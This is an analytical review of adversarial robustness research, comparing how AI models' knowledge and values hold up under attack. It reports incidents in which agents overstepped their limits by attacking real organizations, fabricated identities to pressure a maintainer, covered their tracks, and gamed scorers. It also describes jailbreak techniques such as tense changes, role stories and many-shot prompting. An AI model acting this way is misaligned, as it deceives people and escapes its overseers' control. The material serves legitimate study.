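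Each rate is an average over single runs, like an ordinary quiz score. The failures are mostly mild, however. Looking up an answer online is far less serious than helping someone make a weapon, and AISI cautions that cheating does not necessarily involve intent to deceive. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

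In July 2026 some agents behaved much worse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on a hacking challenge set in two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted without authorization against real people and organizations on the live internet. One agent went further than the rest and tried to get harmful code accepted into a piece of open-source software. It researched the maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

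AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or 8%, but the rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

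The test was also far from typical use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because in some runs an agent went beyond that scope even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

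The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, also began with a test of hacking skill, this time at OpenAI. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack. The Decoder describes it as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution, while METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, they were pursuing a good score, and nobody had asked them to attack a company.

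Anthropic has disclosed four hacking incidents involving Claude, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. When Anthropic searched for similar cases, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A second scan of these found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This suggests there were few such incidents, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because many of those sessions may not have given the model a comparable opportunity.

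Testers can safely repeat such situations in simulations. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A pre-release version of Astra with its filters off did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026).

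These cases don't fit neatly into the table of four measurements. No optimized attacker searched for a prompt that would produce the behaviour, but the testers had set hard tasks and removed safeguards, and sometimes only a forbidden route seemed likely to work. An office worker asking for a summary creates none of these pressures, so measuring a rate for ordinary use would require a representative sample of ordinary sessions, including long ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that the model's most concerning behaviours appeared only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. A model can therefore do well in a short test before release and still fail later in long sessions.

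### Do jailbreaks show that the values were never there?

The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, from February 2026, draws a stronger conclusion from the record of attacks. It considers only requests that no human rater would have wanted a model to grant, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. The rule against helping is simple and appears often in pretraining data, and companies train models heavily to follow it and have a strong commercial incentive to get it right. The model also seems to know the rule even while breaking it. Yet changing the tense, language or file format of a request has often been enough to get an answer, and such changes would not fool a person who understood the rule. The post concludes that safety training taught the models narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce refusals on inputs like those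 in training and fail on others.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had already described this pattern and called it mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can handle some kinds of input in which it never learned to refuse harmful requests. For example, it may have learned to read an obscure encoding from the web without ever seeing a refusal in that encoding. This explains the simple tricks well, and it is a reason to expect most knowledge to be more robust than most refusals. But the difference comes from the range of text each kind of training covered, so a fact that a model met in only a few wordings should be fragile too.

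The post argues that jailbreaks are not merely a lack of adversarial robustness, because the model knows it is breaking the rule. The evidence that models know this is mixed. According to The Decoder, when AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases and often presented prohibited actions as permitted. The models may have been covering up, or they may never have classed the actions as violations. GPT-5.6 Sol fits the post's description better, because it usually rejects unauthorized actions when asked about them but occasionally carries them out anyway.

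One reply in the discussion was that someone can fool a model without its values being at fault. Many jailbreaks tell a story that, if true, would make helping the right decision. A commenter gave the example of a grieving user who says their late grandmother used to recite the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. If that were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do no further harm. The model's moral reasoning is then sound, and its mistake is to believe the story. The commenter took the success of such stories as evidence that models have absorbed a moral system, since a moral excuse would not work on a model without one.

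If this is right, some jailbreaks are closer to failures of knowledge than of values, because the attacker has changed what the model believes about its situation. Anthropic's four incidents partly fit this description, although the false story came from testers who did not know it was false. AISI's incident is less clear. The agent did have internet access, and AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

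Still, belief and value are less separate than the reply requires. How much evidence someone demands before doing something dangerous depends partly on their values. A pharmacist who gives poison to anyone with a sad story has been deceived, but we would also say they don't care enough about the consequences of being wrong.

Other jailbreaks don't deceive the model. One participant in the discussion pointed to strings of gibberish, and a change of tense or file format also gives the model no false reason to help. The simplest method is repetition, which eventually got Llama 2 7B to grant about half of the harmful requests in Nguyen and colleagues' test. The result is also a problem for the post, because none of those requests had worked on a single try. A model like this seems to have learned the rule but to apply it unreliably.

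Another reply is that the question is badly posed, because a language model is not a single agent with one set of preferences. On this view, the model can simulate many characters, and training makes a helpful and harmless assistant the default. Some jailbreaks switch the model to a different character, often by telling it to play someone who ignores all rules, but leave the assistant's values unchanged.

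The post's author replied that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. The author distinguished the claim that it is easy to train a character with good values from the claim that it is easy to make that character dominant enough to keep control of the system under realistic attack. The author takes jailbreaks as weak evidence against the first claim and strong evidence against the second, which the commenter agreed is false. Value robustness concerns what the model does, so a change of character that leads to a nerve agent recipe is a failure regardless of which character is supposed to be speaking.

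The reply about characters also fits poorly with cases where nobody suggests a role. The commenter conceded that many jailbreaks don't seem to work by changing the character. In AISI's incident, the agent was still working on its assigned task when it invented people to deceive a maintainer. Without independent evidence that the character changed, a defender could explain any failure by saying that a different character took over unnoticed, or that repetition works because chance occasionally selects one. The same explanation would also cover factual mistakes, since a model playing an ignorant character will give ignorant answers.

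### A theorem about prompting

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a striking theorem about jailbreaks, though a weaker one than a participant in the thread first claimed. The participant called it solid mathematical proof that nobody can eliminate jailbreaks, saying that a suitable prompt can raise the probability of any behaviour that is not strictly impossible to almost 100%. They retracted this after rereading the paper.

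It starts with a function $B$ that scores every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. A model's score is the average of $B$ over the sentences it produces. The model's probability distribution over text, $\mathbb{P}$, is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the bad part can be tiny but not zero. One can think of the two parts as models of different portions of the training text, such as abusive forums and polite ones. The theorem also assumes that the bad part's average score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number, after any prompt, and that the bad part remains distinguishable from the good part. In text generated by the bad part, the logarithm of the ratio $\mathbb{P}_-/\mathbb{P}_+$ must rise on average by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ with each new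 sentence, however long the text already is.

Under these assumptions, for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

The proof builds the prompt out of text from the bad part. After the model reads such a text $s$, the balance between its two parts changes according to Bayes' rule:

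$$\log\frac{\text{new weight of }\mathbb{P}_-}{\text{new weight of }\mathbb{P}_+} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

The first term on the right is a large negative number if the model is well aligned. The second grows by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average, so it eventually outweighs the first. Suppose $\alpha$ is $e^{-20}$, or about one in 485 million, and $\beta$ is 5. The two parts then have equal weight after about four sentences, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives a length of 4.7 sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences.

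The retracted reading left out $\gamma$. The prompt makes the whole model behave like its bad part, but no worse. Suppose bad sentences score −1 and good ones +1, and the bad part misbehaves three quarters of the time whatever the prompt, so its average score is −0.5. The theorem then guarantees a prompt that makes the model misbehave almost three quarters of the time, but not one that makes misbehaviour nearly certain.

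Another participant objected that the existence of a bad input doesn't make defence hopeless. Every password-protected system has an input that opens it, and the system is secure if finding that input takes too much work. This is a fair reason not to treat the theorem as settling whether jailbreaks can be prevented, but the proof also gives a method for building the prompt. Wolf and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract the model's real bad part, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behaviour and used the copy's text as the prompt. The original model came to resemble the copy after about three sentences, and a protective prompt at the start delayed this by about one more sentence. An attacker using this method first needs a badly behaved copy, and the behaviours tested were agreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are much milder than help with weapons.

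The theorem also covers one simple kind of safeguard. If the developer samples $n$ replies and a reward function picks the best-behaved one, the required prompt grows by only $\log n / \beta$ sentences. This result does not cover a filter that can reject every reply. Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model, because better-aligned models take longer prompts to misalign. But $\beta$ was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the pretrained one. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer, which lengthens the required prompt, but also easier to single out, which shortens it.

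The proof doesn't depend on $B$ being about values. Suppose $B$ gives −1 to false statements about arithmetic and +1 to true ones. The training text surely includes some confidently wrong arithmetic, and if the part of the model that imitates it meets the same two assumptions, the formula guarantees a prompt that makes the whole model get arithmetic wrong. The paper itself gives honesty as an example of a behaviour that $B$ could score. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that values are less robust than knowledge. They could be less robust only if false statements had a smaller $\alpha$ or $\beta$ than harmful ones, and the experiments on agreeableness and immigration don't measure either quantity for matters of fact.

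## How knowledge holds up under attack

To test a model's knowledge fairly, an attacker has to change the question without changing its right answer. The mildest way is to reword it. An attacker can also add an irrelevant sentence, build a false premise into the question, give the model a false document, or argue with it over several turns. The more the attacker adds, the harder it is to tell whether a changed answer is a mistake, since relying on a false document is not necessarily bad reasoning.

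The language models in the main tests came out between 2023 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them. The percentages are therefore better evidence of which attacks work than of how well current models would resist them.

### Rewording

Many of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which cover health, law, economics and other subjects, invite a popular misconception. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusionist's Prompt*, had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to make them harder to read, less formal and less concrete while keeping their meaning. The researchers told it to add clauses, metaphors and emojis, use odd word order, and replace some letters with digits. Four models answered both versions, and GPT-4o graded the answers for factual error from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more error.

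The average error score rose from 2.45 to 4.13 for Google's Gemini 2.0, from 2.94 to 4.78 for GPT-4o, from 3.89 to 6.09 for Llama 2 7B and from 4.23 to 5.52 for Vicuna 7B. (The GPT-4o figures may be for the smaller GPT-4o mini, which the paper lists in its set-up.) Supplying Google search results did not help GPT-4o, whose score still rose from 2.92 to 4.80.

It is unclear how much of this is a loss of knowledge. The rewrites scored only 0.66 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where identical questions score 1 and unrelated ones 0.07, so some may have asked something slightly different. GPT-4o both wrote the rewrites and graded the answers. The scores also include questions the models got wrong in their original form, so they mix fragile knowledge with missing knowledge. In a preliminary trial graded by people, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.67% to between 66.67% and 83.33%, depending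 on the kind of rewriting. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so the trial may have used as few as 12 questions.

The attack was also weak, because GPT-4o followed fixed instructions and received no feedback on whether a rewrite had worked. Further rounds of rewriting caused more errors but also moved the questions further from their original meaning.

### Irrelevant text

Mathematics is a cleaner test, because adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem does not change its answer. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would mislead DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 was slow and expensive to query, so they searched on a cheaper model from the same company, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o took 1,618 problems that V3 had solved and altered each one up to 20 times,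 using feedback from earlier tries, until V3 got it wrong. This worked on 574 problems, or 35%, and R1 also got 114 of those altered problems wrong.

The researchers then checked those 114 by hand. Only 60% still had the same meaning as the original, and R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of these. That leaves roughly 55 real errors, less than half of the apparent successes. The 35% for V3 is probably too high for the same reason, although a program had checked the edits during the search.

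The team took three sentences from the successful attacks that could be added to any problem. They were advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. R1's error rate on 225 new problems was 1.5% without the sentences, and 4.5% when a problem counted as failed if any of the three led to an error. Counted the same way, the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's output was 8%, or 2.83 times its normal rate.

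But the combined rate gives the attacker three chances. If 1.5% is R1's chance of an error on a single run, and errors are independent, then asking the unaltered problem three times would produce at least one error

$$1-(1-0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. The tripling could thus come almost entirely from the scoring rule. Errors probably cluster on the harder problems, which would make plain repetition less effective than this, so the sentences may still have done something. A fair control would have been to ask each original problem three times as well.

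The results for single sentences avoid this problem. Suggesting 175 as the answer doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice raised it by a factor of 1.7. The cat sentence had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by only 24%, although Rajeev and colleagues write in their summary that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Even a doubling is a small effect here, because with 225 problems and an error rate of 1.5%, wrong answers rise from three or four to about seven. The most effective sentence was also the most relevant to the problem, because it proposed an answer.

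The sentences had a clearer effect on the length of replies. In 28% of cases, R1's reply was more than 1.5 times as long as its reply to the original problem. For OpenAI's o1, this happened in 26% of cases. Extra reasoning costs money and takes time, but it is not a failure of knowledge if the answer is still right.

### False premises

An attack can also be a question that takes something false for granted. Sakib, Das and Ahmed (2025), in *Battling Misinformation*, tested eight small open models on questions such as how long the sun takes to go from sunrise to sunset, given that "as we know" it rises in the west. Llama 3.1 8B failed to correct the false premise 4.8% of the time, DeepSeek-v2 48% and Falcon 7B 74%.

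The researchers also replaced "As we know" with "I think" to make the questioner sound less sure. The attack then succeeded less often against six of the models, as one would expect if they were deferring to a confident speaker. But its success rate rose from 53% to 92% against Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, and rose slightly against Llama 3.1. Phi 3 presumably knew the same facts in both versions, so the phrase affected whether it mentioned them.

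This test measures a habit of correcting people more than knowledge. A model that says the length of the day varies with the season has answered the sunrise question correctly, and it may know where the sun rises. Some of the premises also aren't clearly false. None of the eight models pointed out that the Sistine Chapel is in Vatican City, not Rome, and seven did not challenge the claim that the Amazon is the world's longest river, which some sources support. Other failures are more serious. None of the models corrected the claim that the Congo rainforest is the largest tropical rainforest, but the test did not establish whether they knew it was false. To find out, a tester would first ask about the premise on its own, and count a failure only if the model rejected the premise and then built a wrong answer on it.

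### Planted text

In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who sits between a user and a model, perhaps in a browser extension, and adds text to the user's question. They took factual questions from three standard sets and kept those that each model answered correctly. To each question they added either a false statement about the answer (such as a claim that Marie Curie had won a prize that went to Barbara McClintock), a statement borrowed from an unrelated question, or an instruction to give a wrong answer. They asked each altered question ten times and counted the model as right if its most common answer contained the correct one.

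The table gives the percentage of questions that each model still got right, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | False statement about the answer | Unrelated statement | Instruction to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 83 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 66 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70 | 82 | 15 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 76 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 78 | 55 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35 | 61 | 24 |
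| Phi-3.5-mini | 30 | 70 | 50 |

The instruction to answer wrongly was the most successful attack on average, but it gives the weakest evidence of what a model knows. A model that answers wrongly on request has to know the right answer to avoid it. GPT-4o mini's 15% mostly shows that it follows instructions well, as Fastowski and colleagues suggest. The attack still matters for security because the user receives a false answer, but the model has not lost the fact.

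Comparing the other two columns separates the effect of a falsehood from the effect of any added text. GPT-4o did equally well with unrelated and false statements, so the falsehood itself seems to have had almost no effect. Phi-3.5-mini scored 70% with an unrelated statement but only 30% with a false one, and its confidence in its answers rose slightly after the false one. It apparently treated the false statement as information and wasn't merely confused by it.

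### When a changed answer is an error

If Phi-3.5-mini took the false statement as information, it may have been right to do so. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that McClintock won the prize, $C$ the hypothesis that Curie won it, and $d$ a document that names Curie. Bayes' rule says how a reader should weigh them:

$$\frac{P(M\mid d)}{P(C\mid d)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(C)}\cdot\frac{P(d\mid M)}{P(d\mid C)}$$

Suppose such a document is 30 times as likely to name Curie if she won as if she did not. A reader who began 95% sure of McClintock had odds of 19 to 1 in her favour. The document changes the odds to 19 to 30, which makes Curie the better answer, with a probability of 61%. A reader who began 99.9% sure still has odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of McClintock after reading it, so only the first reader should change their answer.

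A changed answer is therefore an error if the model's earlier confidence and the source's reliability do not together justify the change. This is easy to judge for rewording and irrelevant text, which give no reason to change an answer, so any new mistake is an error. Arithmetic is nearly as easy, because a model that can add has no reason to believe anyone who claims that 31 + 26 is 42. In Zaremba and colleagues' test, the model had instructions to ignore the attacker's text, so the text had no authority. By contrast, if a user asks what is written about the prize in a document, "Marie Curie" is the right answer even if the document is false.

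Most real cases lie in between, and a score on false documents alone cannot show whether a model handles them well. A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score but be useless for research, because no document could change its answers. Testers therefore need true documents that correct the model's mistakes as well as false ones that contradict its knowledge. They also need a rough measure of the model's initial confidence, which they can get by asking the question many times without the document. Small models tend to be less sure of what they know, so part of their greater susceptibility may be sensible.

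Responses to sustained argument are even harder to score. Researchers tested them in 2026 by counting how often models abandon right answers after counterarguments. But an argument can contain a good point that the model cannot answer, and then it is reasonable for the model to lose some confidence. It is much less reasonable to give way because someone has disagreed five times without offering a new reason. A tester could separate these cases by comparing arguments with repetition, and by arguing for right answers as well as wrong ones.

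Someone who only wants to know whether users will receive false information can count every false answer, whatever caused it. Comparing knowledge with values takes more care, because many jailbreaks also work by deceiving the model. A tester should treat a model that believed a planted document the same way as one that believed the story about the late grandmother and her napalm recipe, either excusing both failures or counting the first against the model's knowledge and the second against its values.

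### The Go program that lost to a weak player

None of these difficulties arise in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Each game has a clear winner, so nobody has to judge the result. Go programs are also far better than any human, so weak general ability cannot explain a defeat.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions, called visits, before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

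The attackers trained a second network by playing it against frozen copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The new network began with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. It first faced weak early versions of KataGo, then the finished program, and then the finished program with more and more search.

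The first attacker found a trick with the rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, at a point where the scoring rules for computer Go counted the attacker ahead, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while it could still change the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained a new one, and it found something more interesting. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It beat the original KataGo as well as the patched one:

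| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last setting would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search clearly helps as a defence, but it takes a lot of computation, and the system still loses most of the games.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. Its strategy depends on a blind spot in KataGo, which typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. A person sees the threat and saves the stones. Someone who ranked players by average strength would not expect an attacker that loses to amateurs to beat a program that beats professionals.

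More than one sequence of moves can exploit the blind spot. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to exploit it by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that normally makes losing almost impossible.

Finding the weakness required a lot of computing. Training the second attacker took about 2,200 days on a single high-end graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had noticed the problem before, though players had used KataGo for years.

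### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the updated KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after the researchers trained the attacker further against the updated version, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

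Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this contest for another year and tried two defences of their own. A retrained ring attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 version, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training, but a new ring attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

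For their own first defence, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But at 65,536 visits, it still lost 42% of games to one last attacker, whose total training used about a quarter as much computing as the program's. An attacker trained separately with less than 5% of the program's computing won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence made this lightly trained attacker much less reliable, at least when the program searched deeply.

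The Go program KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. Its developer had suggested that this design could explain its trouble with large rings of stones. But a Go program built on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, also lost 78% of games to a ring attacker at 65,536 visits, which rules out the convolutional design as the cause.

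Defending against any fixed attacker proved easy, but defending against a new one was very hard. People see the different rings as much alike and find them about equally easy to stop, but the programs learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general. The forum post on jailbreaks described refusals in nearly the same terms. KataGo has no values that training could have failed to instil, so this pattern of failure is not limited to values.

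The comparison has limits. KataGo's opponent chooses half the moves and can steer the game into positions that practice games never reached. Someone who may only reword a question has much less freedom. A Go program also learns from far less varied material than a language model does. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

### Whether stronger models fall less

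Stronger language models generally resist planted falsehoods better. GPT-4o kept 83% of its right answers, while Llama 2 13B and Phi-3.5-mini kept about a third. But size alone does not explain the differences. Llama 3.1 8B did better than the larger Llama 2 13B, and it resisted false premises far better than DeepSeek-v2, which has twice as many weights.

The pattern is weaker for rewording, where a strong model can lose as much as a weak one and still give better answers. Gemini 2.0's error score rose by 1.68 points and the weaker Vicuna's by 1.29, but Gemini still made fewer errors in total. Its score on the reworded questions was about the same as Vicuna's on the originals.

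Another way to test a fact is to keep the question fixed and make the model's choice of words more random, much as the generation exploitation attack did with refusals. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, took 1,000 questions per set that each of five models answered correctly at a temperature of zero. They raised the temperature in steps to 2.0 and asked each question ten times at every step. Accuracy fell for all five models. The smaller Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o mini and the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 held up better. Answers about numerical facts stayed correct at higher temperatures than answers about other kinds of facts. Because the test doesn't search for a bad input, it measures how firmly a model favours the right answer, and stronger models seem to favour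 it more firmly.

Current models may well resist a planted sentence that misled Phi-3.5-mini, but these attacks were too weak to show that a model's knowledge is robust in the worst case. Most used a ready-made sentence or a single rewrite, and even the search for misleading sentences in mathematics stopped after 20 tries per problem on a substitute model. By contrast, the attack on KataGo took thousands of days of computing and learned from every game. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong against weaker attacks. A model's factual answers might hold up better than those defences against an equally determined attacker, but small losses under weak attacks give little reason to expect it.

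## Tests that set the same attacker on knowledge and on values

The closest thing to a matched test is in the OpenAI paper that contains the two loss formulas. Zaremba and colleagues attacked two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on mathematics, rules of conduct and harmful requests, using some of the same attacks on all three. They wanted to know whether a model becomes harder to mislead when it reasons for longer before answering, not to compare knowledge with values, so they varied the amount of reasoning and gave the models no training against the attacks.

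### Sums, rules and harmful requests

The mathematical tasks were sums and products of two-digit numbers, and harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The attacker tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the right answer plus 1, or seven times the right answer. Its text had to go inside the "ignore" tags. The rules of conduct came from OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave, and the researchers picked rules that a reply either clearly breaks or clearly doesn't. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, a public collection. For the rules and the requests, the attacker could send any text.

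Two attacks were common to all three tasks. One, a many-shot attack, fills the prompt with examples in which a model has done what the attacker wants, and adding examples makes the attack stronger. The other uses a language model as the attacker and gives it up to 25 tries at each goal. After each failure, the attacker receives a description of the target's reply and reasons about what to try next.

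On the mathematical tasks, longer many-shot prompts succeeded more often, but for a prompt of any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. When the goal was seven times the right answer, however, a little reasoning at first made the attack work better, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern. More reasoning also helped against the adaptive attacker and against both attacks on the rules of conduct.

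The results were different for harmful requests, where the many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests. It succeeded up to 25% of the time when the researchers rewrote the requests in the past tense, and more reasoning gave no clear protection. The adaptive attacker succeeded within a few tries no matter how long the model reasoned.

### Ambiguity as an explanation

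The results for the sums and the harmful requests fit the slogan, but the results for the rules of conduct don't. Following a rule is closer to holding a value than to knowing a fact, and the attacker had as much freedom with the rules as with the harmful requests, yet reasoning protected the model against attacks on the rules.

Zaremba and colleagues think the results for harmful requests differed because the requests are ambiguous. The automatic grader compared the model's reply with the original request, not with the attacker's rewritten version. In one case, the original asked how to hide suicide plans from crisis helplines, and the attacker turned it into a request for an educational comparison of privacy technologies. A reply to the new request is relevant to the old one, so the grader counted the attack as a success. But OpenAI's policy allows that reply, so more reasoning can't help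 the model avoid it.

Two other results in the paper support this reading. The researchers also tried 35 ready-made jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests and scored each request by the worst 10% of the replies. Robustness rose almost steadily with the amount of reasoning. They then had 40 people attack o1-preview by hand, and expert judges assessed the replies under the company's actual policies on erotic, illicit, extremist and self-harm content. The attackers, who did not know how much reasoning the model was using, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with 15.6 to 16.8 in between. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each average is rough because it rests on only 20 successful prompts. Reasoning does seem to have made the model's values harder to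 break, but the attackers' success rate stayed well above zero.

Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning also helped little on one task with clear answers. The researchers tested a version of o1 on photographs altered slightly to make image models misclassify them. A photograph of a weevil, for example, has one right label, and labelling it involves no values. Yet more reasoning only lowered the attack's success rate from 46% to 39%, as McDonald, Lei and colleagues point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025).

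The arithmetic test is also a doubtful test of knowledge. To resist the attack, the model had to follow an instruction to disregard the tagged text, and the attacks targeted that instruction. One was a fake system notice saying that all answers were 42 until someone fixed an error. A model that answers 42 has followed the wrong instruction, but it may still be able to add 31 and 26. Zaremba and colleagues classify the sums as policy-compliance tasks. Their study therefore mostly compares clear instructions with vague ones. It gives good evidence that clarity matters, but very little evidence about whether knowledge withstands attack better than values do.

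The results on rules of conduct are also uncertain evidence about values, because OpenAI used an internal set of rules. Resisting attacks on a rule about how to format a reply would be much weaker evidence than resisting attacks on a rule against helping with a poisoning.

### Two attempts to extend the result

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested whether longer reasoning makes 12 open models more robust. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or by inserting the word "Wait" to make the model continue. When the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B correctly ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused about 70% of them at every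 length.

Wu and colleagues also suggest ambiguity as the reason, but their tests differed in another way. In the injection test, the prompt explicitly told the model not to follow any other instructions in the data, while for the harmful requests the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. A model that reasons for longer can reread an order in its prompt, but it may have learned a policy only imprecisely. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the policy on harmful requests into the prompt as well. No attacker reworded the harmful requests, so the flat 70% measures typical behaviour rather than resistance to an attacker's search.

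Wu and colleagues also found that when an attacker can read a model's reasoning, and forbidden content anywhere in it counts as a failure, models score worse the more they reason. One model's score against injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. The researchers explain this with the same formula as for repeated tries, treating each word piece as another chance to fail. How much this matters depends on the task. A bomb recipe in the reasoning is as useful to an attacker as one in the answer, but a model that writes down an injected instruction and then ignores it does no harm. An equivalent standard for knowledge would fail a model for writing a wrong number anywhere in its working, which most good mathematicians sometimes do.

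To investigate the weak result on images, McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of an image-reading model, which had received no training, some training or heavy training on altered images. The attacker used the model's gradients to adjust the picture's pixels so that the model would output an insult. The researchers scored how improbable the insult was on a logarithmic scale, where higher is safer. After 300 steps, an instruction to disregard any text in the picture had raised the heavily trained version's score from 12.4 to 21.1. The instruction did not help the untrained version, on which the attack succeeded. These figures come from only two runs each, but they suggest that thinking about a rule, whether it concerns facts or values, helps only if the model can still interpret its input correctly.

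### Jailbreak methods turned on facts

A different approach is to use jailbreaking methods to attack factual answers. Zhou, Yang and Wang (2025) did this in *Beyond Jailbreaks* with an attack they call JailFlip. They wrote 413 yes-or-no questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone, such as whether a person can fly by holding an umbrella. Each question appeared in two forms, one with the right answer yes and one with the right answer no, and in eight styles, including slang, typing errors, Chinese and German.

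When asked neutrally, ten models answered between 81% and 94% of the questions correctly. When simply asked for a false but plausible answer, they scored between 17% and 78%. Every model scored below 1% under the strongest instruction, which stated the right answer, ordered the model to give the opposite, and forbade any apology, refusal or disclaimer.

A model needs no knowledge to follow such an order, because the prompt supplies the answer to avoid, so the apparent total collapse is not evidence of lost knowledge. The milder request is more informative because it did not contain the answers. GPT-4.1 still got only 19% right, far less than it would have got by guessing. Like GPT-4o mini in the test with planted text, it must have known the answers in order to avoid them.

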